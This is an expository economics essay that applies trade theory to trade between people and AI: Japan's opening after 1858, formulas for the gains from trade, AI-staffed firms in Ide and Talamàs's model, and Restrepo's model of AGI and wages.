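Huber (1971), in *Effect on Prices of Japan's Entry into World Commerce after 1858*, concluded that moving from autarky to trade might have raised Japan's real income by as much as 65%. He looked at a few important goods and the purchasing power of urban wages. The large price changes seemed to support a large gain, but he did not combine them with the quantities Japan actually traded.

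Bernhofen and Brown also object to his choice of period, 1845 to the late 1870s. By the end, Japan had begun to import Western technology, so some of the growth he measured came from producing more with the same resources rather than from exchanging goods at better prices. Urban wages are also a poor measure of a whole country's income, since trade can raise one group's earnings at the expense of another's. Later research by the economic historian Osamu Saitō undermined the wage figures too, finding no general increase in real wages over the period and possibly a substantial decline.

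### Who lost

Saitō's figures suggest that the real wages of urban day labourers halved. This is compatible with a national gain of 7%, because the autarky guarantee does not apply to each group within an economy. It is less clear how much of the labourers' loss trade caused, since these were also years of high inflation, political upheaval and failed harvests.

Imported cotton forced many people in the countryside to change occupation. One historian estimated that up to a fifth of the labour force, most of it rural, moved out of cotton textiles. The effects also differed by region. The silk districts were in the east, around Tokyo, while the west, around Osaka, had specialised in goods such as cotton and sugar that now faced cheap imports. Bernhofen and colleagues found that real rents on dry fields, which grew most crops other than rice, began to fall almost immediately in the west. In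 the east, they changed little until the early 1870s and then rose strongly.

Wages moved roughly the same way in both regions, and the changes were small. Bernhofen and colleagues concluded that the early years of trade enriched workers and landowners in the silk industry more than they impoverished those who had made cotton and iron. They found less hardship than Saitō did, but their results are averages across broad classes of workers, which can hide a group as badly hit as the day labourers.

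### How far the comparison with AI goes

Japan's experience supports the part of the argument about prices. When a less productive economy began trading with a far more productive one, it found plenty to sell and its prices changed a lot. Japan's experience also shows that favourable prices can bring only modest gains. The 7% figure is not a forecast for people trading with AI, because they might buy a much larger share of what they consume from it. In the two-good example, where people spend half their income on imports, trade more than triples their real income.

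Several of the conditions behind Japan's gain depended on its being a separate country. Foreigners could trade at the treaty ports, but their direct investment was limited to one coal mine, so Japan kept its land and British cotton mills did not bid against Japanese farmers for fields. Its government could still change the coinage when the gold trade became ruinous, even though it no longer controlled its tariffs. AI systems and people, by contrast, would draw on the same land and energy under the same laws, and a government that depended on revenue from the AI sector might be slow to act against it.

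Japan's small size secured it good prices only when many foreign traders competed for its business. Japan was as small relative to the rest of the world around 1830 as in 1860, but the Dutch faced little competition and sold woollen and worsted cloth there for two and a half to almost five times the Canton price. The shogun's treasury then resold Dutch goods for more than double what it had paid. Prices fell once Western and Chinese merchants competed in the open ports, though soon after the opening one common worsted still cost 65% more than in Canton.

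Japan also had time to adjust. Mulberry trees, whose leaves feed silkworms, took three to eight years to mature, and tea bushes took at least four. Bernhofen and colleagues estimate that the whole adjustment took 10 to 15 years. The products in which Japan had an advantage stayed much the same during those years. But a person who retrains for work in which AI's lead is small may find that the lead has grown by the time they finish.

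Japan's partners also did not learn to do its work more cheaply during those years. Mostly, Japan learned from them. Bernhofen and Brown expect that the longer-run effects of trade on national income were probably much larger than the gain they measured, and Japan's rapid growth later in the century relied on foreign techniques that its own people applied. People could benefit in the same way from what AI systems discover, if they can still use it in their own work. But AI systems can also learn from people, which could erode the gain from trade as it did in the care example.

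## What small and large countries gain from trade today

Modern economies all trade, so economists can't observe what their prices would be without trade. Instead, they estimate how much real income a country would lose if it stopped trading. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2012) showed that in many standard trade models this loss depends on only two numbers.

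### The home share and the trade elasticity

The home share, λ, is the fraction of its spending that a country devotes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign products. With an elasticity of 5, a 1% rise in the cost of trading across the border cuts imports by about 5% relative to purchases of home products. The formula is

loss from returning to autarky = 1 − λ^(1/ε).

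In 2000, imports made up 7% of spending in the United States, so its home share was 0.93. Most estimates of the trade elasticity lie between 5 and 10. Without trade, the United States would lose 1.4% of its real income if the elasticity were 5, and 0.7% if it were 10. A small country with a home share of 0.70 and an elasticity of 5 would lose 6.9%.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the Armington model, in which each country makes a single product that no other country can make. People earn their income by selling that product, so their real income depends on its price relative to the price of everything they buy. When imports become cheaper, this relative price rises and buyers shift towards imports. If the relative price is set to 1 under autarky, the home share equals the relative price raised to the power −ε. With ε = 5, a home share of 0.70 means that trade has multiplied real income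 by 0.70^(−1/5), or 1.074. Returning to autarky would reduce real income by 6.9%.

Arkolakis and colleagues found that the same formula holds in models where countries can make the same products, and in some where larger firms have lower costs. The formula requires balanced trade and a particular statistical pattern of productivity across products or firms. Melitz and Redding showed in *New Trade Models, New Welfare Implications* that even small departures from such restrictions make the elasticity vary between markets and with the level of trade costs, so the two numbers are no longer enough to calculate the gains from trade.

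### Estimates by country

In *Trade Theory with Numbers*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) applied the formula to 2008 data, then allowed for different sectors and for trade in the inputs that firms buy from one another. The table gives some of their estimates of the real income each country would lose without foreign trade.

| Country | One sector | Many sectors | Many sectors and traded inputs |
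|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| China | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.5% |
| Canada | 3.8% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Germany | 4.5% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| Belgium | 7.5% | 32.7% | 54.6% |
| Hungary | 8.1% | 29.8% | 53.5% |
| Average of all economies covered | 4.4% | 15.3% | 26.9% |

In every column, small countries tend to gain more relative to their income. The share of American spending that goes to imports has barely changed since. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) puts it at about 8%, which would mean a loss of 1.7% in the one-sector formula with an elasticity of 5.

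The estimates grow with the number of sectors because a country's average home share can hide products it hardly makes. Suppose a country spends 10% of its income on a sector where its home share is 1%, and buys everything else at home. Its overall home share is about 0.90, so the one-sector formula gives a loss of 2%. If we apply the formula to each sector and weight the results by spending, the loss is nearly 9%. Levchenko and Zhang found that one-sector formulas understate the gains in their model by as much as two-thirds. The understatement is larger for countries whose productivity varies more between sectors.

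Including traded inputs raises the estimates further, because cheaper imported parts make domestically produced goods cheaper, and some of those goods are also inputs. If inputs account for half of production costs, the loss in the one-sector examples roughly doubles, to 2.9% for the large country and 13.3% for the small one.

The larger figures depend on the assumption that buyers spend a fixed fraction of their income on each sector, whatever the prices. If a country can barely make some product, the formula then predicts an almost total loss of real income, even though in practice people would buy something else. The one-sector formula can understate the loss. For Japan in the 1870s, when imports were less than 4% of GDP, it would give a loss of about 0.8% at an elasticity of 5, a tenth of the upper bound that Bernhofen and Brown calculated from actual autarky prices.

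A large gain relative to income is also different from a large share of the total gains. Suppose the small country with a home share of 0.70 trades only with one very large partner. It spends 30% of its income on imports, and because trade is balanced, its partner spends the same amount on imports from it. With an elasticity of 5, the partner gains about a fifth of that amount, or 6% of the small country's income. The small country gains 6.9% of its own income, only a little over half of the two countries' total gains.

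This split is far more even than in the two-good economy because the large partner buys things it could not make as cheaply itself.

### A partner that grows without limit

In one of the models the formula covers, published by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum in 2002, countries can make the same products. It resembles the many-goods model of Dornbusch and colleagues, except that each country's productivity in each product is drawn at random from a Fréchet distribution, in which very high values are rare but have no upper limit. The trade elasticity measures how similar the draws are. When it is high, productivities are close together and countries gain less from trade.

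If trade costs nothing, everyone buys each product from the cheapest source, so all buyers divide their spending between the producers in the same way. The share of spending that an economy devotes to its own products, its home share, then equals its share of world income. If people earn 1% of world income and the AI sector earns the rest, people spend 1% of their income on their own products and 99% on the AI sector's.

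The following table applies the formula to this case, with an elasticity of 5. It starts from a point where people and the AI sector earn equal amounts and then adds machine-hours.

| Machine-hours, compared with the start | Human share of world income | Human real income, compared with autarky | Human share of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 50% | × 1.15 | 50% |
| × 14 | 10% | × 1.58 | 66% |
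| × 250 | 1% | × 2.51 | 75% |
| × 63,000 | 0.01% | × 6.31 | 81% |
| × 16 million | 0.0001% | × 15.8 | 82% |

Human real income keeps rising, whereas in the two-good economy it stopped at 3.16 times its level without trade. It passes that multiple once people earn less than about 0.3% of world income. But when people are already a tiny part of the economy, a million-fold increase in machine-hours multiplies their real income by only 10 and divides their share of world income by 100,000.

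People's share of the gains, however, never reaches 100%. In the limit, if trade ended, people would lose practically all of their income, and the AI sector would lose an amount equal to a fifth of people's income. People therefore get five-sixths of the gains in that case.

Whether the gain has a ceiling depends on how far apart relative productivities can be. In the two-good economy, people's highest productivity relative to AI capped their wage. With Fréchet productivities, there is no highest value, so however high the human wage, people's relative productivity is higher still in some products. These products quickly become scarce as the wage rises. With an elasticity of 5, doubling the relative productivity required reduces the share of products that meet it to about one thirty-second of what it was. But the model has infinitely many products, so some always remain, and people need fewer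 of them as their share of the economy shrinks.

For people's gains from trade with AI to keep growing forever, there must be products in which an hour of human work produces more than a machine-hour, others in which it produces a thousand times more, and so on without limit. If AI systems can do every job with a finite amount of compute, and the number of jobs is also finite, then people's relative productivity has a maximum, which limits their gains.

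We can't tell from data on countries which assumption is right for AI, because no country has a home share close to those at the bottom of the table. Hungary's estimated loss of 8.1%, the highest in the one-sector column, implies a home share of about 66%. A Fréchet distribution that describes trade well at that level may be badly wrong at a home share of 1%. The elasticity also matters more when the home share is that low. If it were 10 instead of 5, people with 1% of world income would have 1.58 times the income they would have without trade, instead of 2.51 times.

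Hungary earns far less than 1% of world income, so without trade costs its home share would be far below 1%. Distance, borders and many services that people can only buy locally keep it at 66%. People would capture only a small part of the gains in the table if dealing with AI systems were as costly for them as foreign trade is for Hungarians.

### When larger markets have lower costs

The two-good economy and the Eaton–Kortum calculation assume constant returns to scale. But in many industries, a firm must pay for a factory or a design before it can sell anything, so its cost per unit falls as it sells more. Paul Krugman showed in 1980 that such industries tend to gather in large markets.

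Suppose a firm builds only one factory, to save the cost of a second. It can sell 90 units in a large country and 10 in a small one, and shipping a unit between them costs $1. The firm pays $10 for shipping if it builds in the large country and $90 if it builds in the small one, so it will choose the small country only if its other costs, such as wages, are at least $80 lower there. This home-market effect gives the large country more than its proportional share of the industry, higher wages, or both.

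People and AI systems would be in the same places, so shipping costs would not separate them as they do two countries. But a firm that has to pay for a design before it sells anything would still want to design for the buyers who spend the most. If AI systems spent money for themselves, people might end up with fewer products designed for them.

The gains formula still holds when all industries have the same economies of scale, but when these differ, a country's gains also depend on which industries it specialises in. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare recalculated their many-sector estimates assuming that every firm makes its own variety and that its unit costs fall as it produces more. The average gain hardly changed, but the German gain rose from 12.7% to 17.6%, while the Greek gain fell from 16.3% to 4.7% and the Russian one from 18% to 0.9%. The estimates rose for countries that trade had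 moved into industries with strong economies of scale and fell for those it had moved out of them.

A country of the second kind can even end up worse off than it would be without trade. Frank Graham, whose objection to Mill helped establish the small-economy result, used this possibility to argue for tariffs. Suppose a country's farmers each grow a sack of wheat a day, and its watchmakers each make one watch a day if the watch industry is large but only half a watch if it is small. For a while, a sack of wheat buys 1.1 watches abroad, so the watchmakers turn to farming. If a sack later buys only 0.9 watches, the country would do better to make its own again, but the first person to return to watchmaking would make only half a watch a day. Everyone therefore keeps farming, and a day's work gets the country 0.9 watches instead of the one it got before trade.

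This breaks the autarky guarantee, because although the country could refuse to trade, its workers decide individually, and none can restore the lost industry alone. People could be in the same position if they left large-scale industry to AI and moved into care work. However, economies of scale would also make autarky worse for them, because a small economy would have to make everything in small quantities.

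When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare added traded inputs to these calculations, Russia's gain became negative, at −2.1% in one version and −7.1% in another. Russia's gain was 30.7% when they treated inputs the same way but assumed perfect competition. They had to use simplified figures for the inputs each sector buys because the model gave no finite gain for any country with the real figures. The negative results are therefore weak evidence that Russia loses from trade, but they show how much the estimates depend on assumptions about scale.

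### Imports that drive out home products

With economies of scale, the more productive partner can also lose from trade. In *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*), Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2025) proved that a country is better off without trade if its partner's productivity is low enough, even with no tariffs or transport costs. The less productive partner, however, would lose if trade ended.

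In a model that Krugman published in 1979, each firm makes its own variety of a product and has to hire some workers before it can produce anything. People like having many varieties, but they buy none of a variety if its price is above a certain level, called the choke price.

Suppose buyers want no units of a variety at $10 and one more unit for every dollar below that. If a home variety costs $5, they buy 5 units and spend $25. Those units are worth $37.50 to them, because they would have paid almost $10 for the first and only $5 for the last, so their surplus is $12.50. A foreign variety from an unproductive country might cost $9.90. At that price they buy a tenth of a unit, and their surplus is half a cent. If they spent the same $25 on many such varieties, their total surplus would be about 13 cents.

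Buyers still choose to import, because each purchase is worth slightly more to them than it costs. But home firms must export to pay for the imports, so each firm produces more. Because the number of workers is fixed, fewer firms can operate, and some home varieties disappear. When the partner's productivity is very low, the remaining home varieties cost the same as before, and people buy the same amount of each. Consumers therefore lose the large surplus they got from each variety that disappeared, and the small quantities they import give them hardly any surplus in return.

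In the main numerical example, two countries have equal populations, and the more productive one loses from trade if its partner is less than about a fifth as productive. Above that level, people buy enough of each foreign variety to make up for the home varieties they have lost. *Bad Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, also derived the lowest import tariffs that would guarantee a gain from trade.

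The gains formula cannot capture this loss because it assumes demand without choke prices. Under that assumption, the first tiny quantity of any new variety is extremely valuable, and Morgan and colleagues confirmed that the productive country then gains in the standard case. They consider choke prices more realistic, partly because new competitors can then push prices down. The loss also depends on why the partner is inefficient. If its workers are productive but setting up a firm there is expensive, the productive country can gain from trade, because the few foreign firms are large and sell a lot of each variety.

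If people are the less productive partner, they still gain from trade in this model. But the AI sector loses from it and so has a reason to end it, whereas in the two-good economy the AI sector was indifferent. That reason would be weak if people were few, because the productive side's loss grows with the relative size of its partner. Individual AI buyers would also have no reason to stop importing, so only a collective decision to ban trade would bring back the lost varieties.

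*A Monopoly Reason Why Autarky Might Be Best for a Large Country* (Shachmurove and Spiegel, 2005) describes another way the large partner can lose. Without trade, a monopolist in the large country makes profits at the expense of its customers, and this income stays in the country. With trade, a foreign rival takes some of the profits. Real income rises in the small country and falls in the large one, although everyone in the large country except the monopolist benefits.

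### Are small countries as dependent on trade as the models imply?

If size lowered costs as much as it does in these models, small countries would be much poorer than large ones, even after gaining more from trade. *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects* (Ramondo, Rodríguez-Clare and Saborío-Rodríguez, 2012) compares this prediction with data on 26 rich countries.

The analysis assumes that a larger population has more ideas and therefore better technology. Under the central assumption about the strength of this effect, doubling a country's population raises income per worker by about 19%. Trade partly offsets the disadvantage of being small. In the full model, Denmark gains 22% from trade and the United States 2.2%. The table compares predicted and actual real income per worker, after adjusting for differences in education and equipment.

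| Real income per worker (United States = 100) | Denmark | Average of the six smallest countries |
|---|---|---|
| Model with economies of scale only | 33 | 30 |
| With international trade added | 38 | 33 |
| With trade costs inside countries added | 81 | 71 |
| Actual | 94 | about 100 |

Accounting for trade with other countries closes less than a tenth of the gap between the first prediction for Denmark's income and its actual income. Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating a large country as a single market. The researchers divided the 26 countries into 287 metropolitan areas and used distance to estimate the cost of trading between them. A firm in California has to pay to reach customers in New York, so American firms benefit less from their large home market than the simpler models predict.

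These internal costs also partly explain why small countries import less than expected. In the data, a country that is 10% larger has an import share about 2% lower. The model predicts a difference of almost 4% without internal trade costs and a little under 3% with them.

Even the full model predicts that small countries are poorer than they are. One possible reason is that it leaves out their use of ideas from abroad. In an earlier version, Ramondo and colleagues let multinational firms carry technology across borders, but the model still overstated the benefits of size unless trade inside countries was costly.

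Small countries therefore do well partly because large ones get less out of their size than theory suggests. An AI sector might get more out of its size, because software that one AI system writes in California can be running in New York a moment later. Its data centres and factories would still have to move materials and power over long distances.

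## Firms in which AI agents outnumber people

The models so far treat people and AI systems as separate economies that exchange finished products. At work, they are more likely to share a task. An AI system might draft contracts and pass the hard clauses to a lawyer, or a new employee might ask an AI system for help. Ide and Talamàs (2025) modelled such firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* and calculated what each person would earn. In their model, when AI agents are plentiful enough, the small-economy result also holds inside the firm, and the person gets the whole surplus from each match with an AI agent. Many people still earn less than they did before AI.

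### Workers and helpers

People in the model differ in how much they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has time for one project, and each project comes with a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. If someone solves it, the project yields one unit of output, and otherwise it yields nothing. A person with knowledge 0.4 can solve any problem of difficulty up to 0.4, so working alone they produce 0.4 units on average.

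Firms can do better by having one knowledgeable person help several others. The workers attempt the projects and ask for help only when they get stuck. If their helper has knowledge 0.9, nine in ten of their projects succeed, however little the workers know themselves. But each request takes up a fraction h of the helper's working time, whether or not the helper knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck with probability 1 − z, so one helper can serve

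n(z) = 1 / [h × (1 − z)]

workers. If h is 0.5, a helper can serve five workers with knowledge 0.6, but only three and a third with knowledge 0.4. (The fraction is harmless, because it only means that ten such workers need three helpers.)

Workers divide tasks according to comparative advantage. Knowledgeable people can apply what they know to many projects instead of one by helping others, and people who know little gain the most from being able to ask for help.

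### Agents that have to work alone

An AI agent in the model runs on one unit of compute and can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can do, in the same time. Unlike people, all agents know the same things, because every unit of compute can run the best available AI model. One agent therefore can't usefully help another.

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than people can work with. They defend this by citing the long exponential growth of computing capacity and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. The assumption does not require very many agents. Suppose AI has knowledge 0.6, h is 0.5, and people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone who knew less than AI had an AI helper, and everyone who knew more spent all their time helping AI workers, they would occupy about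 2.2 agents per person. Any further agents would have to work alone. But fewer than 0.8 per person would be enough, because many people do better working with one another.

An agent working alone produces 0.6 units on average, and competition between firms makes 0.6 the rent for its compute. The rent is the same for an agent that works with people. A firm needn't offer more, because it can hire an agent that would otherwise work alone, and the owner of the compute has no reason to accept less. Similarly, in the two-good economy, the AI sector's own costs set the price of care once the sector made some care itself.

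### Who gets the surplus

For example, in a firm where an AI agent with knowledge 0.6 helps people with knowledge 0.4, the agent can help three and a third people, and together they produce 3⅓ × 0.6 = 2 units. The firm pays 0.6 for the agent, and competition forces it to pay the remaining 1.4 in wages, or 0.42 each. Each person would have earned 0.40 working alone.

If a person with knowledge 0.9 helps five AI workers, the team produces 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units and pays 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the agents. The person keeps 1.5, compared with 0.9 for working alone. All six working alone would have produced 3.9 units, so the match creates a surplus of 0.6. The person gets all of it, and the agents earn the same as they would have alone.

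In general, with AI knowledge a, a person with knowledge z earns

a × [1 − h × (1 − z)] when an AI agent helps them, and

(z − a) / [h × (1 − a)] when they help AI workers.

The first gain is small because each request for help takes 0.5 of the agent's time. If it took more than about 0.56, a person with knowledge 0.4 would do better working alone. In the model, this time represents the burden of dealing with people. The model also puts all knowledge on a single scale, so an AI that knows more than someone can solve every problem that person can. Actual AI systems fail at some things that most people find easy, so people have more to offer than the model allows.

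The agents' rent is low because their only alternative to working with a person is working alone. Suppose there were also a larger AI model with knowledge 0.9 that needed two units of compute. One such agent could help five of the smaller ones, and the team would produce 4.5 units of output from seven units of compute, or 0.64 per unit of compute. The rent would rise from 0.60 to 0.64, and the person with knowledge 0.9, whom two units of compute could now replace, would earn 1.29 instead of 1.5. Ide and Talamàs consider several AI technologies and find that only the most capable survives if all need similar amounts of compute, but that weaker ones can coexist with it if they need much less. People's share of the surplus is therefore less secure if AI systems of different sizes can form their own firms.

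### What people earned before AI

Working alone, a kind of personal autarky, is the right benchmark for measuring who gains from a match. But it is a poor guide to whether AI has made someone better off, because most people worked with others before AI.

Most of Ide and Talamàs's illustrations assume that knowledge is spread evenly and h is 0.5. In that case, everyone belonged to a firm before AI. People with knowledge above 0.76 were helpers and the rest were workers. A worker with knowledge 0.4 had a helper with knowledge 0.92, so the worker's project yielded 0.92 units on average. The worker took up 0.3 of the helper's time. Since the helper earned 1.21, this help cost 0.36 and left the worker with 0.56. That is well above the 0.42 the same person could earn with an AI helper.

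The following table applies the paper's wage formulas to this population, for AI agents that can do projects as well as help with them.

| Person's knowledge | Working alone | Before AI | AI with knowledge 0.6 | AI with knowledge 0.85 | AI with knowledge 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
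| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average wage | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

When AI has knowledge 0.6, a person with knowledge 0.4 earns 0.49 because they still have a human helper. In this population, AI becomes worth using as a helper only when its knowledge exceeds two-thirds. Until then, the wage this person could earn with an AI helper, 0.42, is only a minimum. If knowledgeable people were much rarer, more workers would have to rely on AI, and a person with knowledge 0.4 could earn that minimum.

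The human helper knows less than before, though, because the most knowledgeable people have left to supervise AI workers. AI workers know more than most human workers, so they need less of a supervisor's time. The person with knowledge 0.4 now has a helper with knowledge 0.80 instead of 0.92. This helper costs 1.04 instead of 1.21, but the saving doesn't make up for the extra projects that fail.

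### Winners and losers

When the AI agents' knowledge is 0.6, people with knowledge above about 0.7 gain and everyone else loses. The average wage rises by about 5%, but roughly 70% of people are worse off. The agents earn 0.6 whether or not they work with anyone, so all of the gains from trade with AI go to people, though only to a minority of them.

Ide and Talamàs prove that total wages must rise when AI arrives, however much the AI knows and however knowledge is distributed among people. Firms could still form the same human teams as before. If total wages were less than those teams used to produce, a firm that rebuilt them would make a profit, and other firms would copy it until wages rose. This is the autarky guarantee, and again it covers people only as a group. An individual worker may lose a helper who can earn more elsewhere.

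Ide and Talamàs also show more generally that a person with exactly the same knowledge as AI always loses, because AI is an abundant substitute for them and their wage falls to what they would earn alone. Any winners are at the two ends of the knowledge scale. Some people at the top always gain as long as AI knows less than the best people and, as in the example, helping takes little enough time that nobody worked alone before AI. People at the bottom gain only if AI knows enough, which in the example is at least 0.71. With AI at 0.85, about 63% of people gain at the bottom and 5% at the top, while the people in between, many of whom used to earn their living as helpers, lose.

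A person with knowledge 1, the highest level, earns 2.00 whether AI has knowledge 0.6 or 0.85. Better agents gain less from being helped, but they need it less often, so one person can supervise more of them, and the two effects cancel out. When AI has knowledge 0.6, the person supervises five agents and adds 0.4 units to the output of each. At 0.85, the person supervises thirteen and a third agents and adds 0.15 units to each. The wage stays at 2.00 however close AI gets to 1. But when AI can solve everything the best people can, they have nothing left to help with, and their wage drops to 1.00. Most other people do well at that point, because everyone can rent an excellent helper for one unit of output. In the example, only about the top fifth earn less than they did before AI.

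Once some agents work alone, adding more agents doesn't change any of these wages. With AI at 0.6 and three agents per person, the owners of compute receive 1.8 units per person, and wages make up 29% of all income. With 300 agents per person, wages are the same but make up 0.4% of all income.

### AI that can only assist

Many AI systems can answer questions but can't complete a project on their own. In the model, such an agent produces nothing alone, and because there are more agents than people can use, some stand idle and the rent for compute falls to zero. The small-economy result then favours people even more, because they trade at the price AI would have had without them, which is now zero.

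People helped by such an AI keep everything they produce. If the AI's knowledge is 0.6, a person with no knowledge earns 0.60, compared with 0.36 before AI and 0.32 alongside agents that can also do projects. About a third of people in this example use the AI. Human helpers have to pay the others more to keep them, so a person with knowledge 0.4 earns 0.62 and one with knowledge 0.9 earns 0.93, down from 1.14. If the AI's knowledge were below 0.36, nobody would use it even for free, because the least knowledgeable people already earned 0.36 with human help.

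Ide and Talamàs conclude that a rule against autonomous AI would reduce both inequality and output. It would also raise total wages, but only slightly in the example, where the average rises from 0.72 to 0.74. With three agents per person, total output would fall far more, from 2.52 units per person to 0.74, and the owners of compute would bear the whole loss. Whether people would want such a rule therefore depends a lot on who owns the compute, since someone with even a modest share could easily lose more in rent than they gain in wages.

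The distinction may also explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. Ide and Talamàs cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which an AI assistant made the less skilled staff of a customer-support centre much more productive and barely helped the experienced ones. They contrast it with an analysis by Berger and colleagues, who found that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, job advertisements became rarer for entry-level office work and more common for executives. In the model, AI that assists workers produces the first pattern, and a fairly basic AI that works on its own produces the second. The job advertisements are weaker evidence, because much else in the economy changed after 2022. The two studies also measure different things, employers' demand for workers and workers' output, so their results could differ even if AI's autonomy had nothing to do with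 it.

Ide and Talamàs (2024) examined another limit on AI in an earlier version of the paper, where a project requires a second kind of ability that AI lacks. AI again can't produce anything alone, the rent for compute is again zero, and everyone specialises in supplying the missing ability. All the gains from AI go to labour. As in the two-good economy in which AI could not make care, this result lasts only until AI acquires the ability it lacks.

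### Too little compute, and too much

If there are too few agents for any to work alone, people compete for them and the rent rises above 0.6. The first agent would earn as much as a person with the same knowledge earned before AI, 0.69. At that rent, a person with knowledge 0.9 who supervised five agents would keep 1.04, less than the 1.14 they could earn by helping human workers. AI would be the smaller partner and its owner would take the gain, as the AI sector did in the two-good economy when it had a single machine-hour. As compute grew, the rent would fall towards 0.6 and the gain would pass to people.

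More compute does not always benefit workers. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are always more projects than people and agents together can take on. Without this assumption, agents that didn't work with people would have nothing to do, and people whom AI outperformed might have nothing to do either. Ide and Talamàs also work through the case in which agents outnumber the available projects. The rent for compute then falls to zero, as it does when AI can only assist, but workers no longer get all of the benefit. A project's owner can staff it for free with an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, so they won't pay anything to a person with knowledge 0.4. Everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed. People who know more still find work on the problems that AI can't solve, but project owners, who earned nothing while projects were plentiful, now take part of the gain.

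People therefore capture the whole surplus only if compute is plentiful compared with their own time but still scarce compared with the work worth doing. The model takes both quantities as given, and Ide and Talamàs don't explain where projects come from. If cheap compute keeps creating new projects, compute may stay scarce compared with the work worth doing. If projects need something that compute can't supply, such as a site, a licence or a paying customer, the projects' owners could end up with much of what workers receive in the model.

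## Restrepo's economy, where compute can do all valuable work

In Ide and Talamàs's firms, people keep the whole surplus only while compute is scarce compared with the work worth doing. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* makes this scarcity permanent, because in his model more compute always produces more output. He finds that if computers could do every kind of valuable work and the stock of compute kept growing, wages would eventually approach the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, while labour's share of income would approach zero. The wage result matches the small-economy result, with the AI sector as the large partner.

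### Human work measured in compute

Output in the model depends on how much of each kind of work gets done, from surgery to bricklaying. People and AI systems can both contribute. For each kind of work ω, the total amount is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω),

where L(ω) is the human hours and Q(ω) the compute that go into it. The number α(ω) is the compute it takes to replace one human hour. In the care-and-goods economy, it is 0.1 machine-hours for care and 0.01 for goods.

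Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. He defines AGI as the know-how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, even if that amount is impractically large. He counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of compute. He extends the assumption to work that seems to need a human touch, arguing that enough compute could make up for whatever a machine lacks. As an example, he asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human.

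He also assumes that compute grows without limit. The rest of the model is standard. It has constant returns to scale, and each kind of work has a diminishing marginal product, meaning that each additional unit adds less to output than the one before. Markets are competitive, so workers and compute earn their marginal products.

### Bottlenecks and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. His examples include growing food, producing energy, science and national security. Other work is supplementary, meaning output can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work stay within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

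Supplementary work is a narrower category than these examples imply. Care in the two-good economy is a bottleneck, because buyers always spend half their income on it. If AI could not provide it, its price would rise as fast as the number of machine-hours. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast on the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell suggests a looser test, that work is supplementary if buyers can replace it with other things fairly easily. But in the standard formula he has in mind, the value of one more unit of work still rises without limit as the economy grows, unless the substitutes are perfect. Work is supplementary only if there is a price that buyers won't exceed however rich they become.

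AI systems eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If they made only goods and left all care to people, only the supply of goods would grow with compute. Care would become so expensive that the owners of compute would use some of it to provide care. Restrepo illustrates this in his slides for a talk on the paper, *We Won't Be Missed*, by asking what use a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

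Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, because Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two countries to specialise completely, not both, as many people assume. If the other country is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price, and in Restrepo's model AGI is the large country.

### The wage as the AI sector's autarky price

Suppose all work is a bottleneck, so that AI does some of everything. An hour of human work then frees α(ω) units of compute for use elsewhere, and the economy is exactly as well off as if it owned that much more compute. We can therefore convert all human hours into compute and add them to the rest. With constant returns, output is proportional to the total:

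output = A × [Q + the sum of α(ω) × L(ω) over all kinds of work],

where Q is all the compute in the economy and A is the output from one unit of it. People earn the most in whichever work they can do that takes the most compute to replace. If replacing an hour of that work takes α* units of compute, their wage is A × α*.

In the care-and-goods economy, an hour of human care replaces 0.1 machine-hours, which could make 10 units of goods instead. An hour of factory work is worth only 1 unit, so people choose care and earn 10 units of goods an hour, as before. Their 100 hours are equivalent to 10 machine-hours. The AI sector has 100 machine-hours, so it and the people together produce as much as 110 machine-hours would.

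Now suppose there were no people. The AI sector would have to divert α(ω) units of compute to get one more unit of some kind of work, and each unit of compute could have produced A units of output. The autarky price of that work is therefore A × α(ω). Because of constant returns, A is the same with or without people, so people sell their work at its autarky price. The owners of compute earn A × Q in both cases and gain nothing from the trade.

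The paper's title refers to this zero gain. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In the care-and-goods economy with 1,000 machine-hours, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the people stopped working.

Some people may do only supplementary work, which AI might never take over, but that doesn't raise their pay. Suppose some people can only sing, and buyers never pay more than 4 units of goods for an hour's performance, live or AI. An AI performance of the same quality would take 0.2 machine-hours, which could instead make 20 units of goods, so nobody uses AI for singing. Singers keep their jobs but earn at most 4 units of goods an hour, while carers, who compete with AI directly, earn 10.

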